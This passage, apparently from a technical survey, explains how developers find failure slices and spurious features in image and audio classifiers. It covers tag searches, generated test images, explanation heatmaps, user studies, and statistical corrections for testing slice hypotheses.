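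Chen and colleagues tested both methods on three models, using 100 predicted slices for the bear classifier, 20 for pose estimation and 40 for detecting cars and pedestrians. The table shows how far average performance on the predicted slices fell below each model's overall performance.

| Method | Image classification | Pose estimation | Object detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag substitution | −7.6% | −34.5% | −64.6% |
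| GPT's predictions | −18.4% | −27.2% | −18.0% |

Both methods pointed to harder images on average. But HiBug2 normally requires a gap of 20 points for an error slice, and both drops for classification and one of the two for detection are smaller than that, so the average predicted slice in those three cases would not count as one. Because these are averages, some slices may still have severe failures while others have none.

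Tag substitution may work well in detection because some tags make an object hard to find regardless of its other tags. If a detector misses small, dark, partly hidden cars, it will probably also miss small, grey, partly hidden ones. In classification, one tag can matter much more. For example, changing a teddy bear from white to brown could remove its resemblance to a polar bear.

Overall performance is also an easy baseline for both methods. A harder test would compare them with randomly chosen combinations of tags, which would show how much the choice of tags adds. If the images come from the validation set, a low score shows only that the method can find weak groups in existing data. Showing that it predicts failures beyond that data requires new images.

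A developer should treat a predicted slice as a hypothesis. If the validation set has no examples of the slice, the developer can take photographs, search for existing images or generate new ones.

### Testing a described group with generated images

Because HiBug describes slices in words, a developer can use the descriptions as prompts for an image generator. Chen and colleagues tried this with a model that sorts photos into ten classes. For each class, they filled a prompt template with the tags of the 200 slices with the highest error rates. A prompt could describe, for example, several black dogs with a person in a snowy background. They used Stable Diffusion to generate 1,000 images per class from these prompts and, for comparison, another 1,000 per class from prompts containing only the class name.

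The classifier was wrong on 35.5% of the 10,000 images made from HiBug's tags, compared with 16.6% of those made from class names alone and 12.7% of real test photos. The higher error rate on the images made from tags is what one would expect if HiBug had found real weaknesses.

Generator mistakes are another possible explanation. A detailed prompt is harder for a generator to follow, so an image meant to show a dog may not contain a recognisable dog, and the classifier is then marked wrong for not finding one. Suppose a quarter of the images made from HiBug's tags fail to show the right class, and the classifier is marked wrong on all of them. If its error rate on the remaining images were 14%, the total would be 0.75 × 14% + 25%, or 35.5%. In this hypothetical case, the described groups would be barely harder to classify than ordinary photos.

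Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may have trouble matching both the class name and the tags. They limited the experiment to this task because Stable Diffusion couldn't produce suitable images for their lipstick and shop-product tasks. Newer image generators probably follow prompts more closely, but someone should still check a sample of the images by eye. A comparison set would also help, generated from equally detailed prompts with tags from slices where the model does well. If the model fails much more often on the original set than on the comparison set, prompt complexity probably isn't the reason.

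Gao and colleagues compare AdaVision with a system by Wiles and colleagues that clusters a model's errors, captions each cluster and tests it on new images generated from the caption. They report that failure rates were orders of magnitude higher on AdaVision's topics, and attribute the difference to the person who guides its search. The two systems also got their images in different ways, which may explain part of the gap.

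### What outside images can show about deployment

A model may fail on web photos of a kind it will rarely be given in use. The topics in the AdaVision study included toy bananas, lemon clip art and witches flying on brooms. These are reasonable tests for a program that sorts pictures on the internet, but a supermarket's fruit scanner doesn't need to recognise clip art. Users can mark such images as off-topic, provided they have a clear idea of where the model will be used.

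Even relevant photos may look different from those the model will receive. People often photograph a stop sign because it looks interesting, and they tend to center it. A car's camera records signs at an angle, from far away and through a dirty windscreen. A detector could do well on web photos of snowy signs and badly on the road, or the other way round.

Gao and colleagues checked whether their results depended on LAION-5B by collecting 50 more images for each of the 30 topics from Google Image Search. The classifier was right on 76.7% of these and 72.6% of the LAION images, so the weaknesses appeared in both sets and are unlikely to be peculiar to one collection. Both sets came from the web, however, so the comparison doesn't show how the classifier would do on images from a car or a factory.

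The search engine also affects which members of a group appear. CLIP returns the photos that best fit the description, and these may be the clearest ones. It may miss a stop sign almost buried in snow, although that sign would be the hardest for the detector. The failure rate on the retrieved photos would then be lower than the group's true rate. Gao and colleagues warn that CLIP gets worse at retrieval as descriptions become more complex, especially when they include relations such as who is holding what. They also expect problems with medical and satellite images, which are scarce in LAION-5B and unfamiliar to CLIP.

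Neither retrieved nor generated images show how common a group is. Suppose a detector misses 24% of snowy stop signs. If snow covers 0.5% of the stop signs a car passes in a year, these misses are about 0.12% of all the stop signs it passes. In a region where snow covers 10%, they are 2.4%. The web photos would be the same in both cases, so the developer has to get the frequency from another source, such as weather records or the cars' own recordings.

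A company can avoid many of these problems by searching its own unlabelled data. Gao and colleagues note that any large collection of images can replace LAION-5B in AdaVision. A company with thousands of hours of dash-cam footage could search it for snowy signs and label only what it finds. The pictures would come from the right cameras, and the company wouldn't depend on an outside search index. If the footage contains only a handful of snowy signs, web photos and generated images can still help show whether the hypothesis is worth a trip to collect more.

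## Looking for spurious features with model explanations

The methods described so far look for groups with low accuracy, but a spurious feature may not produce such a group. If every waterbird photo in both the training and validation sets has water in the background, a model that relies only on the background can still classify every photo correctly. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, call this being "right for the wrong reasons" and point out that the usual performance measures don't reveal it. A developer could collect photos of waterbirds on land to test for this, but would first have to suspect that the model relies on the water. Explanation methods, which analyse how a trained model reaches its predictions, could raise that suspicion.

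### What each kind of explanation would show

Suppose a bird classifier relies on backgrounds and labels a landbird at a lake "waterbird".

A feature attribution method scores each pixel by its influence on the prediction, and tools display the scores as a heatmap. The simplest score is the gradient, which is how much the output for "waterbird" would change if the pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the photo, and Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a baseline, such as a blank image, to the photo. In the heatmap for this photo, the lake should be bright and the bird dim.

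A concept method scores a named feature instead of pixels. With TCAV, the user collects example images of a concept, such as water, and TCAV measures how strongly the output for a class depends on that concept. "Water" should score high for "waterbird". TCAV works on ordinary networks, whereas CB-SLICE needs a concept bottleneck model. However, TCAV can only score concepts the user has thought of.

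Training-point ranking lists training images by their estimated influence on one prediction. For example, influence functions estimate how the loss on the lake photo would change if a given training image had more weight in training. Images of waterbirds on similar lakes should rank near the top. The user then has to notice that these images share a lake background with the photo, because the ranking doesn't show which part of each image mattered.

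### Heatmaps and the people who read them

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested heatmaps on three types of bug. Data contamination is a fault in the training data, such as a spurious feature or wrong labels. Model contamination is a fault in the model's parameters, such as when code accidentally resets some of them. Test-time contamination is an input unlike the training data.

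To create a spurious feature, the researchers put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals, so it had learned the backgrounds. They compared heatmaps from 15 methods with an ideal map that marks only the background, using structural similarity (SSIM), on which identical images score 1. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 on a looser standard, which adjusted the ideal map using each method's own output for the background alone. Most of the maps therefore marked the background, at least when it was as large and distinctive as a sky.

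Heatmaps were less useful for the other bugs. When the researchers gave 10% of the training images wrong labels, an image's heatmap looked much the same whether the model had learned from the right label or the wrong one (similarity of 0.73 to 0.99). They also reset a network's learned weights layer by layer, starting at the top. Resetting the upper layers hardly changed the maps from some methods, including Guided Backpropagation.

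The team then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photos of dogs with the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings for three of the models:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
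|---|---|---|---|
| No bug | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Spurious background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most participants who saw the model with the spurious background reported that the heatmaps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but their ratings varied widely and some still recommended the model. Participants rejected the models with other bugs more firmly, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. Checking whether predictions are correct won't expose a spurious feature that still leads to the right answer. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may rely less on predictions in tasks where they have no expertise. For example, someone who can recognise a dog's breed may not be able to judge a diagnosis from an X-ray.

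### When nobody knows what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied a harder case, in which an engineer checks a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays without knowing that it relies on a hospital tag in the images. If none of the X-rays she examines contain the tag, the heatmaps cannot highlight it.

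The researchers planted three features in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photos: a small text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They paired each feature with one class. To measure a model's reliance on a feature, they added it to images that the model had not assigned to that class and calculated the fraction that switched to it, called the spurious score. For example, if adding the tag to 200 such X-rays moved 180 of them into the class "pre-puberty", the score would be 0.90. They called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for a feature, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three.

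They then compared heatmaps using SSIM, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives results for the tag in hand X-rays.

| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Meaning of a high score | Gradient | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection (K-SSD) | Spurious model on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag | The method marks a feature that the model uses | 0.65 | 0.81 |
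| Cause for concern (CCM) | Spurious and normal models, both on untagged images | The user gets no warning | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| False alarm (FAM) | Spurious and normal models, both on tagged images | The two models look alike | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| False alarm against the ideal map (FAM-GT) | Normal model on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag | The method marks a feature that the model ignores | 0.56 | 0.61 |

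A tag that is highlighted in an explanation map is weak evidence that the model relies on it. The gradient maps matched the tag almost as well when the model did not use it (0.56) as when it did (0.65). On dog photos, they matched it slightly better when the model did not use it (0.76 against 0.71). Guided Backpropagation was the best method for finding a known tag in the hand X-rays, but also the most prone to false alarms. The 2020 experiments suggest that this is because its maps depend little on the model's upper layers, so it may highlight a conspicuous tag in almost any model.

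None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there. A map could at best highlight the background, leaving the user to guess that the blur mattered rather than the scenery.

The cause-for-concern result is harder to interpret. A similarity of 0.37 is weak on the researchers' scale, so the two models' gradient maps did differ on untagged images. But an engineer with only one model can't make that comparison, and she would have no reason to connect an odd-looking map with a missing tag. Interpreting the number would also require knowing how similar the maps from two normal models are.

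TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them directly, and it was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps. It had difficulty detecting the blur even when they tested for it directly. When they tested only other concepts, the scores for the spurious and normal models did not differ significantly. Training-point ranking worked if the test image contained the planted feature, because more of the top-ranked training images then contained it too. But the ranked list can be falsely reassuring, because images that share the tag also share the class.

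Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious features and gave the other group no warning. Participants again rated the models from 1 to 5, and the table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
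|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, participants gave the spurious model a 3 if they saw any explanation and a 4 if they saw none. The explanations made them somewhat more cautious, but a 3 is the middle of the scale, and influential training images lowered the rating of the normal model just as much. The only participants who rejected the spurious model had both a warning and TCAV scores.

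These results support using explanations to check for a spurious feature that a developer already suspects. A developer who suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag should compute the heatmap on a tagged X-ray, for the class associated with the tag in training. A TCAV test should use the same class, and a ranking of training images should start from a tagged X-ray.

### Explainer Divergence Scores

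Explanations may contain traces of a shortcut even when people fail to spot it. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the person with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether it came from a spurious or a clean model. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 50% is no better than guessing.

They objected that the 2022 measures use different units for different kinds of explanation and are hard to interpret. In a toy test, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on K-SSD, while ideal heatmaps scored 1. On the new measure, the noise scored 51% and the ideal heatmaps 82%, which makes the noise much easier to recognise as useless.

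For each planted feature (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), the researchers trained 100 spurious and 100 clean models to recognise simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each type and tested it on explanations from the other 30. The ranges below cover the three planted features.

| Explanation | Flat shapes (dSprites) | Three-dimensional shapes (3dshapes) |
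|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

On the three-dimensional shapes, heatmaps gave at least 98% accuracy even for images that lacked the planted feature and belonged to an unrelated class. This result contradicts the claim that explanations carry no information about a shortcut when the feature is absent from the image. However, Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that a person could use.

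The classifier doesn't help a developer find an unknown shortcut. It learned from 140 models that the researchers had already sorted into spurious and clean, and they tested it on the same planted feature. A developer with one model and no idea what is wrong has no such training set. The classifier might also have learned some other consistent difference between models trained on altered and unaltered images. Its success therefore doesn't contradict the poor results in both user studies.

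### Grouping heatmaps

A person who inspects explanations one by one may never see the ones that reveal a spurious feature. Idahl and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on sentences from film reviews, after removing every negative training sentence that contained the word "movie". Its accuracy on test sentences with that word fell to 47.5%, because it had learned to treat "movie" as a sign of praise. Word heatmaps made this easy to notice, but only in sentences with "movie", which made up less than 3.3% of the data. At that rate, a person who reads 20 random explanations has about an even chance of seeing no such sentence, and at most a 14% chance of seeing two or more. Idahl and colleagues criticise earlier studies for showing participants only examples that contained the bug, and suggest clustering explanations to summarise them.

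Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, had already proposed a method for this, Spectral Relevance Analysis or SpRAy. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.) As Lapuschkin and colleagues describe it, SpRAy has four steps:

1. It computes a heatmap for each image by layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network and divides the output score among the pixels.
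2. It shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. It links the heatmaps in a graph, with stronger links between more similar ones, and looks for clusters with strong links inside and weak links between them.
4. It uses the graph's eigenvalues to judge how many clusters there are. Four well-separated clusters, for example, give four eigenvalues near zero and then a jump.

The developer then looks at a few clusters instead of thousands of heatmaps. For the invented lipstick classifier, one cluster might centre on the mouth and another on the hair. The photos in the hair cluster would show the developer when the model uses the wrong part of the picture.

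*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applies SpRAy to handwritten digits in which half the zeros are red and every other digit is white. A model could identify the red zeros by colour alone but would need the shape for the white ones. Someone who checked the heatmaps of only a few white zeros would see nothing wrong, so individual heatmaps can't establish that a model consistently avoids shortcuts.

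Even the clusters take a long time to review when there are hundreds of classes. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) therefore scores each class by how cleanly its heatmaps separate into clusters, so a person can start with the most suspicious classes. A clean separation may have a harmless cause, such as a difference between flying and perched birds, so someone still has to interpret the clusters.

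### Tracing a shortcut to the training images

Clustering heatmaps doesn't help if the spurious feature is missing from the images being examined. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) describes a method that searches for the feature in the training images instead. The method, training feature attribution, combines training-point ranking with heatmaps to show which part of which training image influenced a prediction.

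For each training image, the method calculates how the model's parameters would need to change to reduce the loss on that image, and does the same for the test image. The influence score is the cosine similarity between the two directions of change:

influence = cos(∇*L*(test image), ∇*L*(training image))

Here ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. A positive score means learning from the training image would help with the test image, and a negative score means it would hurt. The method then measures how much a slight change to each pixel of the training image would change the score, and shows the results as a heatmap.

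To test this, Bacha and George trained a model to tell sheep from cows, using training images of sheep that had a red square in the corner. The model often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM, an ordinary heatmap method, mainly highlighted the sheep, which didn't reveal the cause. The most influential training images showed sheep with the red square, and the new heatmaps highlighted the square.

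Bacha and George also checked whether the highlighted pixels matter. They kept only the top 20% of pixels in a training image, gave the model one training step on what was left, and measured the loss on the test image. Over 1,000 pairs of images, the loss fell by 0.078 on average, whereas it rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20% of pixels. The advantage over random pixels was no longer statistically significant when they kept 70%.

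The method examines one prediction at a time, so a developer would have to look at several mistakes to see whether the same feature recurs. A red square in a fixed corner is also much easier to recognise than a blur or a type of background.

### Several shortcuts in one dataset

A model may use different shortcuts in different images, and averaging all the heatmaps would hide this. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) separates these patterns using two extra models. One is a reference model trained on the same task, with data balanced to remove the suspected correlation. The other is trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as gender.

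The method divides each image into a grid and ranks the cells by their importance to each model. It then calculates:

shortcut score = corr(*u* − *û*, *v* − *v̂*)

Here *u* holds the ranks for the model under test, *v* holds those for the attribute model, and *û* and *v̂* are the parts of *u* and *v* that the reference model's ranks can predict. A high score means that the model under test and the attribute model share a pattern that the task alone does not explain. The method splits the score among the grid cells to make a shortcut map, makes a similar map for the task, and uses both maps to sort the images into eight groups.

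Achara and colleagues tried this on five datasets with planted correlations. For hair colour in CelebA, the training data contained 4,500 blond women but only 500 blond men, and the proportions were reversed for people without blond hair. One type of network had a 24-point accuracy gap between its best and worst groups, compared with 7 points for the reference model. The task maps concentrated on the hair and the shortcut maps on the lower part of the picture. In one group, the model was wrong on nine of the ten most typical images. The people in these images were mostly male and mostly blond.

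The researchers displayed this group and one other because they had the highest error rates, so it doesn't represent all eight. In a broader and more convincing test, they formed the groups on half of the test images and used them to rank the other half by risk. The 20% of images ranked riskiest contained well over 20% of the errors across all five datasets.

The maps need careful reading because unusually low attention from both models can make a cell count towards the shortcut, and covering the marked regions had inconsistent effects on the gaps between groups. The developer must also name the attribute in advance and have balanced data for it. Achara and colleagues' method can therefore show where a suspected shortcut appears and which images it affects, but it can't find shortcuts that nobody already suspects.

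### Recurring concepts in sound

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) look for unsuspected shortcuts by putting many explanations into words. Their method silences parts of a recording to see which 100-millisecond segments affect the classifier's output, then keeps roughly the most important 10%. Six audio-language models describe what remains. A text model condenses each model's descriptions of 30 clips per class into five recurring concepts. The method keeps a concept if it appears in the results for at least three of the six models.

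The researchers chose five pairs of sounds that occur together in real recordings. For each pair, they trained one classifier on clips that contained both sounds and another on clips without the second sound. They judged a classifier to have learned the shortcut if it did significantly worse when the second sound was missing from the test clips. The table shows results for the classifiers trained on clips with both sounds. Recall is the average of the recall for the target class and the recall for all other classes combined.

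| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with both | Recall without the second | Related concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

The classifiers learned four of the five shortcuts, and the method clearly identified three. For the bird classifier, the method found only "Continuous Sound", so a person would have to listen to the clips to recognise wind. One of the six audio-language models identified the wind, but a developer can't know in advance which model will be most accurate.

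Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but most of the cases were easy. For the five classifiers trained without the second sound, the clips didn't contain that sound either, so there was no laughter or speech to describe. Only the dog classifier could have produced an informative false alarm, because its clips contained a clock that it had not learned to rely on. A stronger test would be to explain the clean applause classifier's decisions on clips with laughter. If "Laughter" still appeared in the explanations, the method would be describing what is in the recording, whether or not the classifier uses it.

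The lists also contained unplanned concepts, including "Beep", "Explosion" and "Crowd Noise" for applause without laughter. The researchers attribute the beep to music that their method had cut into fragments, and the explosion to a mistake by an audio-language model. Crowd noise could be a real shortcut, since 21 of the 30 applause clips had crowd-related labels. To find out, a developer would need to test the classifier on applause without a crowd.

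## Turning a slice into a hypothesis and testing it

Tag searches, clusters and heatmaps help a developer guess where a model fails. The developer still has to turn each guess into a hypothesis and test it on images that weren't used to form it, because people who describe slices are often wrong about the model.

### How often people get it right

To measure how often this happens, Johnson and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 model to recognise objects in everyday photos from COCO, without planting any faults. They picced five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each, they made four slices with Domino, four with PlaneSpot and four by randomly selecting photos the model had missed, for a total of 60. The random slices represented what a developer would see when scrolling through unsorted errors.

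Fifteen computer-science students each saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. Each slice appeared as 20 photos, with red borders around those where the model had missed the object. For each slice, the students described one group that covered as many photos as possible, marked the photos that fitted it, and rated how hard the slice was to describe. Three students saw each slice, and the study produced 180 hypotheses in total.

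To test a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank the photos of that object by how well they matched the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that did match, without knowing which method had produced the hypothesis or how well the model had done on the photos. They then compared the model's accuracy on the matching photos with its accuracy on the 100 photos closest to the object's name alone. A hypothesis counted as correct if the gap was at least 20 points. They found fewer than 15 matching photos for 44 hypotheses, which left 136 to test.

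Of the 136 hypotheses, 70 (51%) were correct. The share correct was 35% for random errors, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Students found slices from both tools easier to describe than random errors. On average, they matched about 13 of the 20 photos in a slice to their description, compared with about 9 for random errors.

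### Why a coherent slice can mislead

In this study, coherence did not predict whether a hypothesis was correct, although earlier evaluations had often treated it as a sign that a slice was useful. For the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, the rank correlation between the number of matching photos and the size of the gap was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When at least 15 of the 20 photos matched the description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two tools.

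Johnson and colleagues suspect that this happens because the tools select for errors. Suppose a model finds the train in 73% of all train photos, and also in 73% of 200 photos of trains in snow. It misses 54 of the snowy trains. A tool that favours errors could return 20 snowy photos that include 14 of those misses. Every photo would fit "trains in snow", and accuracy on the slice would be 30%, even though snow makes no difference to the model's accuracy. Large groups on which the model does no worse than usual are especially likely to produce such slices, because they contain many errors to select.

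*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that takes a description of a group and tries to find every matching example, so a developer can measure accuracy on the whole group.

The students also disagreed with each other. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and for 30% all three descriptions differed. This count was generous, because two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought they were. Some slices may contain more than one group, since people in a pilot study that allowed free descriptions often named two at once, such as silhouetted giraffes or giraffes with a striped animal. A team could have several people describe each slice and test each description separately.

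### Limits of the study

The researchers measured the gap in three ways. The table shows the share of hypotheses that were correct under each, which depends heavily on the measure used.

| Matching photos | Compared with | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the description | 100 photos closest to the object's name | 35% | 49% | 73% | 51% |
| Closest to the description | All photos of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% | 37% |
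| Closer to the description than to the object's name | All photos of the object | 48% | 67% | 89% | 68% |

CLIP tends to return clear, typical views. The model being tested found the broccoli in 88% of the 100 photos closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli photos. In their main analysis, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to retrieve both the group and the comparison photos so that this bias would affect both. The correction may be imperfect. If the "broccoli on pizza" photos were only as hard as the average broccoli photo, the model would find the broccoli in 58% of them, and the group would appear to have a gap of 30 points.

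The retrieval method in the last row retrieves a higher share of photos that fit the description, but those photos are harder for the model. In a trial with five hypotheses, 75% of the photos it retrieved matched the description, compared with 48% for the simpler method. The model was right on 30% of those matching photos, compared with 47% of the simpler method's matching photos. Domino came first and random errors last under all three measures, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

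The study provides little evidence about rare cases, because the researchers could not test hypotheses with few matching photos. The paper's appendix lists 51 tested hypotheses for random errors, 44 for PlaneSpot and 43 for Domino. These counts add up to 138 instead of 136, but they suggest that about 17 of each tool's 60 hypotheses went untested, compared with 9 for random errors. Some verdicts are also uncertain, because with 15 photos and an accuracy near 50%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 25 percentage points either way.

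The test photos came from the same collection that the tools had searched, so some may have been in the slice itself, which would make a hypothesis more likely to pass. The significance tests compared individual hypotheses, but only 15 people wrote them and three people described each slice, so the results are probably less certain than the published p-values imply. The participants were students looking at familiar objects, whereas a radiologist who knows the images well might describe a slice of X-rays more accurately.

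### Slices that arise by chance

A tag search doesn't hand-pick errors as clustering can, but it checks so many slices that some will have low accuracy by luck. HiBug2's rules allow a rough estimate of how often this happens. (The percentages here are arithmetic based on those rules, not results that Chen and colleagues report.)

With the ResNet18 bear classifier's accuracy of 71.2% and a minimum gap of 20 points, the cut-off is 51.2%. A slice of ten images, the smallest that HiBug2 keeps, therefore qualifies with five or fewer correct. Suppose the slice has no real deficit, so the model has a 71.2% chance of being right on each image, and suppose its errors are independent. The probability of exactly *k* correct out of *n* is then:

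C(*n*, *k*) × 0.712ᵏ × 0.288ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Adding this up for *k* from 0 to 5 gives about 13%. The same calculation for larger slices shows how quickly the problem shrinks:

| Images in the slice | Most correct that still qualifies | Chance of qualifying with no real deficit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 13% |
| 20 | 10 | 3.7% |
| 30 | 15 | 1.1% |
| 50 | 25 | 0.1% |

Out of 1,000 harmless ten-image slices, about 130 would therefore be on the list. The number of chance findings among this classifier's 1,086 error slices depends on the sizes of all the slices that HiBug2 searched. HiBug2's final filter removes few chance findings, because a slice with low accuracy by chance usually has lower accuracy than its parents.

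In practice, slices share images, so their results are not independent. This doesn't change the expected number of chance findings, but it makes them occur in groups. A few images that the model happens to misclassify can lower the accuracy of dozens of overlapping slices, and a developer could easily mistake this for a real pattern.

### Correcting for many tests

A significance test at the usual 5% level wrongly flags a harmless slice up to one time in 20. A slice search can involve thousands of such tests, and Chung and colleagues point out that even eight have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁸).

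The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, a slice passes only if a result that bad would occur by chance less than 0.005% of the time. For the bear classifier, a ten-image slice could pass only if the model got all ten images wrong, because the chance of one or none correct is 0.01%, which is above that limit. The correction therefore prevents most false alarms but misses nearly all small slices.

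The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported slices. It sorts the slices from lowest to highest p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the slice were harmless. With 1,000 tests and a 5% limit, it would report the first 20 slices if the twentieth p-value were no higher than 20/1,000 × 5%, or 0.1%.

Both methods require the number of tests in advance, which Slice Finder doesn't know because it stops searching once it has found as many slices as the user wants. Chung and colleagues therefore used alpha-investing. The search starts with a budget for false alarms, uses some of it on each test and adds to it whenever a slice passes. Slice Finder tests the largest slices first and risks the whole budget each time, assuming that real problems tend to come early in that order. One early failure could therefore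 leave nothing for the slices that follow. On census data, alpha-investing was slightly more accurate than the other two methods.

A developer using tags can also estimate the number of chance findings directly. Shuffling the "right" and "wrong" marks among the images removes any real link between tags and errors, and the developer then runs the search again. Suppose HiBug2 found 900 error slices with shuffled marks and 1,086 with the real ones. Most of the list could then be luck. If it found only 50 with shuffled marks, most would probably be real. Repeating the shuffle several times gives a steadier estimate and takes little extra work, because HiBug2 doesn't need to tag the images again.

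These corrections assume that an image's place in a slice doesn't depend on whether the model got it right, so they don't work for slices that a tool built from the errors themselves. Domino uses the labels and predictions to form its groups, so it can produce groups with low accuracy even when the errors have no pattern. Such slices need a test on new data.

*Measurement Under Selection* (2026), a paper on auditing language models, treats HiBug2, Domino and similar tools as sources of candidates, provided developers keep validation separate from any search that used the errors. Its own method, JANUS, compares descriptions of errors with artificial decoys, but lacks the formal guarantees of some older decoy methods.

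### Why gaps shrink on new data

Real error slices also tend to look worse in the data where a search found them than in new data. The search picks the slices with the lowest measured accuracy, which favours those where the model is weak and also happened to make more errors than it typically would. On new images the model is still weak on these slices, but its measured accuracy is usually higher.

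Suppose a search covers 1,000 slices of ten images each. The model's true accuracy is 71.2% on 900 of them and 40% on the other 100. If the search flags every slice with five or fewer correct predictions, it would flag about 117 of the 900 harmless slices and 83 of the 100 weak ones. These 200 slices would all have a measured accuracy of 50% or lower, but their average accuracy on new images would be about 58%.

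Chen and colleagues ran this kind of check on the original HiBug. They selected slices by validation accuracy, then gathered images with the same tags from a separate pool and measured accuracy again. The table shows the slices that were at least 20 points below the model's overall validation accuracy.

| Task | Accuracy on new images, all slices | Highest validation accuracy allowed | Accuracy on new images, chosen slices | Remaining gap |
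|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 90.7% | About 71% | 80.4% | 10.3 points |
| ImageNet10 (ten kinds of object) | 87.3% | About 67% | 77.4% | 9.9 points |
| Retail products | 77.8% | About 58% | 53.9% | 23.9 points |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the slices' low performance generalises to new images, and on average it did in all three tasks. But for lipstick and ImageNet10, about half of the 20-point gap disappeared, and the gap probably shrank by more than that because many of the chosen slices must have started more than 20 points below the overall accuracy. For lipstick, slices at least 20 points below the overall accuracy scored 80.4% on new images, only slightly below the 81.9% for slices at least 10 points below.

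The retail slices stayed below their cut-off, so they show no sign of shrinkage. Some shrinkage can't be ruled out, though, because the paper doesn't give the chosen slices' average accuracy on the validation set. These figures are averages over many slices, so a developer can't use them to decide whether a particular slice is real.

### A procedure for testing one hypothesis

The simplest way to get a fair test is to set some labelled data aside before the search begins. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) describes a recent method that works this way. It learns a rule for which examples belong to a slice, freezes the rule and then evaluates the slice on data that the search never touched. A developer can do the same with a description in words:

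1. Write the description so that another person could apply it. For "people feeding a giraffe", Johnson and colleagues required at least one person in the photo, and food either in the person's hand or in the giraffe's mouth. Someone standing near a giraffe did not count. Words such as "far away" need a similar rule. The developer should also choose the reference data and the smallest gap worth fixing at this stage, before seeing any results.
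2. Draw new matching images without looking at the errors. A random sample is best. If the developer has to use a search engine, the reference images should come from the same engine. Whoever decides which images match shouldn't see the model's predictions. A person should also check any automatic matches, because Zhang and colleagues warn that poor or imagined matches can create a high error rate where the model has no systematic failure.
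3. Include counter-examples. Johnson and colleagues note that many tools retrieve images similar to those that support a hypothesis, and they suggest looking for images that contradict it. These include matching images that the model gets right, which a random sample will contain in the correct proportion. Similar images without the described feature are also useful, because they show whether the description names the right feature.
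4. Compute the performance gap and its 95% confidence interval. With accuracy *a* on *m* reference images and accuracy *b* on *n* images from the group, a common approximation is:

   *a* − *b* ± 1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*m* + *b*(1 − *b*)/*n*)

5. Keep the hypothesis if the whole interval is above the smallest gap worth fixing, and drop it if the whole interval is below. If the interval includes that gap, collect more images or narrow the description.

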